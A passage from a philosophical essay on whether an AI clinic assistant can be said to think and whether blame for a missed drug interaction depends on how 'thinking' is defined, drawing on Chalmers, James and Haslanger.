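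Reasons-responsiveness doesn't completely escape the trade-off. A lookup table qualifies if "recognise" means only that the output changes with the facts, and there is no agreed test for the stricter reading, on which a system must see itself as bound. Researchers could still test a lot between these extremes. They could check whether the assistant treats serious bleeding as a reason when the drugs are unfamiliar, whether it gives way to a doctor who only repeats the order more loudly, and whether it gives way to one who explains that the patient stopped taking the blood thinner a month ago. The more of these tests a system passed, the better its claim to be thinking would be, and the more plausible it would be that this kind of thinking matters for blame.

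### Banning the word "think"

Since so much depends on the definition, the dispute may seem to be only about words. The American philosopher William James described an argument of that sort. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and his friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. Once the friends see this, they have nothing left to argue about. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

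*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose the clinic's manager says that the assistant thinks, the pharmacist denies it, and both agree to give up "think", "understand" and "reason". They may discover that the manager meant only that it can work out unfamiliar drug interactions, and the pharmacist only that it feels nothing. If each accepts the other's point, and they also agree about blame, their dispute was verbal. But they might still disagree about any of these questions:

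- Did the blood thinner in Monday's record cause the warning?
- Can the assistant work out an interaction that was not in its training data?
- Does it have experiences?
- Would it be fair to blame something that could weigh harms but had no experiences?

Experiments could answer the first two questions. The other two are harder, because people may run out of simpler words for what they disagree about. Chalmers thinks this can happen in real disagreements. He says these have reached "bedrock", and his examples include disputes about what is conscious and what people ought to do. Questions about what someone deserves seem similar. Others, including Dennett, deny that consciousness is bedrock. They think that once we know what a system can notice, report and do, there is no further fact about whether it is conscious.

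Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions. For example, "thinking₁" could mean solving unfamiliar problems by a general procedure, and "thinking₂" could mean doing so with experience. The manager and the pharmacist might agree that the assistant thinks₁ but doesn't think₂, and still disagree about whether blame requires thinking₂. That disagreement is about the linking premise, and definitions can't settle it. Some researchers have coined new terms for a similar reason. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, to avoid suggesting that models know things the way people do.

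The disagreement between Floridi and Sanders and a sceptic who reserves "moral agent" for things that can deserve blame is close to verbal. Véliz and Semler have a more substantive disagreement, because even if both gave up the term, they would still disagree about whether something that had never felt pain could grasp what is bad about causing it.

Leighton says most people in the debate agree about what language models do and that models lack mental states, and disagree only about how to interpret this. That overstates the agreement, since Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT has beliefs and desires. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also traces many disputes about understanding to different criteria, but adds that clarifying concepts can't by itself determine whether AI systems understand. Researchers still have to run experiments and argue about what blame requires.

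The phrase "the AI" may cause trouble as well as the word "think." *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that asking whether "the AI" thinks assumes the phrase refers to something unified enough to have thoughts. If the manager means the model together with its stored notes, and the pharmacist means the model alone, they could agree on every definition and still be talking about different things.

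### Three ways to choose a definition

People who need a definition often start from ordinary usage. Masley is fairly sure that if he took a current model back to 1960, serious people would say that someone had built a machine that thinks. He may be right, but their reaction would only show how they used the word, and they might have changed their minds after learning how the machine worked. It would be strange if the assistant became open to blame because people had started to use a word differently.

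Chalmers accepts the way people use words as modest evidence. If people value what they call knowledge, finding out what the word refers to is some evidence about what is worth having. Similarly, people excuse someone who "didn't think" in some cases and not in others, which may be a clue to what they believe blame requires. But the clue could mislead about AI systems, because people learned the word "think" from cases involving only people and animals.

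Scientists choose definitions that help them explain and predict. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows it has lungs and warm blood. A biologist has good reason to use "fish" differently, because a whale is biologically more like a cow than a cod. A psychologist might likewise define thinking to cover processes that work and fail in similar ways. This could be the best definition for psychology, but we couldn't use it to decide who deserves blame, just as we can't use the best definition of "fish" to decide whether whaling is wrong.

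Another way to choose a definition is to ask what people need the word for. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because state law required fish oil to be inspected. A leading naturalist testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury decided that whale oil counted as fish oil. That could be a sensible reading of an inspection law even if it is wrong as zoology. The philosopher Sally Haslanger takes a similar approach to words such as "race" and "gender", asking what people need the concepts for and which meanings would serve that purpose best. Leighton applies the same idea to language models, and would add a demanding requirement, such as Grice's, only where a particular purpose calls for it.

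Purpose is the best guide to defining the word in the linking premise, because there the word has to pick out something that blame depends on. Ordinary usage and science can suggest candidates, but someone still has to show that each one matters for blame. The same clinic may need another definition when it decides how far to trust the assistant, because a system that responds reliably to dangerous combinations may be safe to use even if it recognises nothing as a reason.

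### Is this circular?

Choosing a definition of thinking for its effect on blame can look like cheating. Suppose the clinic's lawyer prefers a definition on which the assistant thinks, because the managers could then blame the assistant for what happened on Tuesday. Using that definition as evidence that the assistant deserves blame would be circular, because the lawyer chose it only to blame the assistant.

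But one can also base a definition on cases that people had settled before they considered the assistant, such as the seizure, the mislabelled bottle and the two-year-old. Those cases pointed to control, knowledge and a grasp of moral reasons. One can then investigate whether the assistant has these, without knowing the answer in advance. Similarly, doctors set the threshold for a blood test using patients whose diagnoses they already know, and then use the test on a new patient.

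The comparison also shows a weakness in this method. A threshold that works for adults may be wrong for newborn babies. The settled cases all involve conscious beings, so they fit both a definition that requires experience and one that doesn't. Choosing between those definitions by what they imply about the assistant would again be circular, so the choice needs a separate argument, such as Véliz's claim that only something that has felt pain can understand harm.

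Some people choose a definition for its effects on society. Chalmers mentions that someone who thinks talk of free will encourages harsh punishment might prefer to define free will so that nobody has it. That can be a reasonable proposal about how to use the term, but it isn't evidence about what any prisoner deserves. The same applies to defining thinking so that machines never qualify, to keep attention on the people who run them.

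Another worry is that the word "thinking" is unnecessary once the definition lists control, knowledge and a grasp of moral reasons. That is true, and the argument would be clearer without it. The argument would still include a claim that could be false, because the assistant may or may not have those capacities.

### When the definition doesn't matter

Someone who rejects the linking premise outright doesn't need to define thinking, because if blame or credit requires no thinking of any kind, the verdict on the assistant doesn't depend on whether it thinks. But people often reject only one version of the premise. Semler, for example, denies that blame requires experience but thinks it requires moral understanding, so she needs to explain what moral understanding is.

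The choice of definition also doesn't matter when all five lead to the same verdict. All five imply that a printed table of dangerous drug pairs doesn't think and that the doctor who signs the prescription does, so we can ask whether she was careless without choosing a definition.

This can happen with the assistant too. Suppose the clinic finds that its software removed the blood thinner from Tuesday's record before the model saw it, and that the model had no way to notice. The model is then not to blame for Tuesday under any definition, because either it has an excuse or it isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed. The staff can find out who set up the software without first agreeing on what thinking is.
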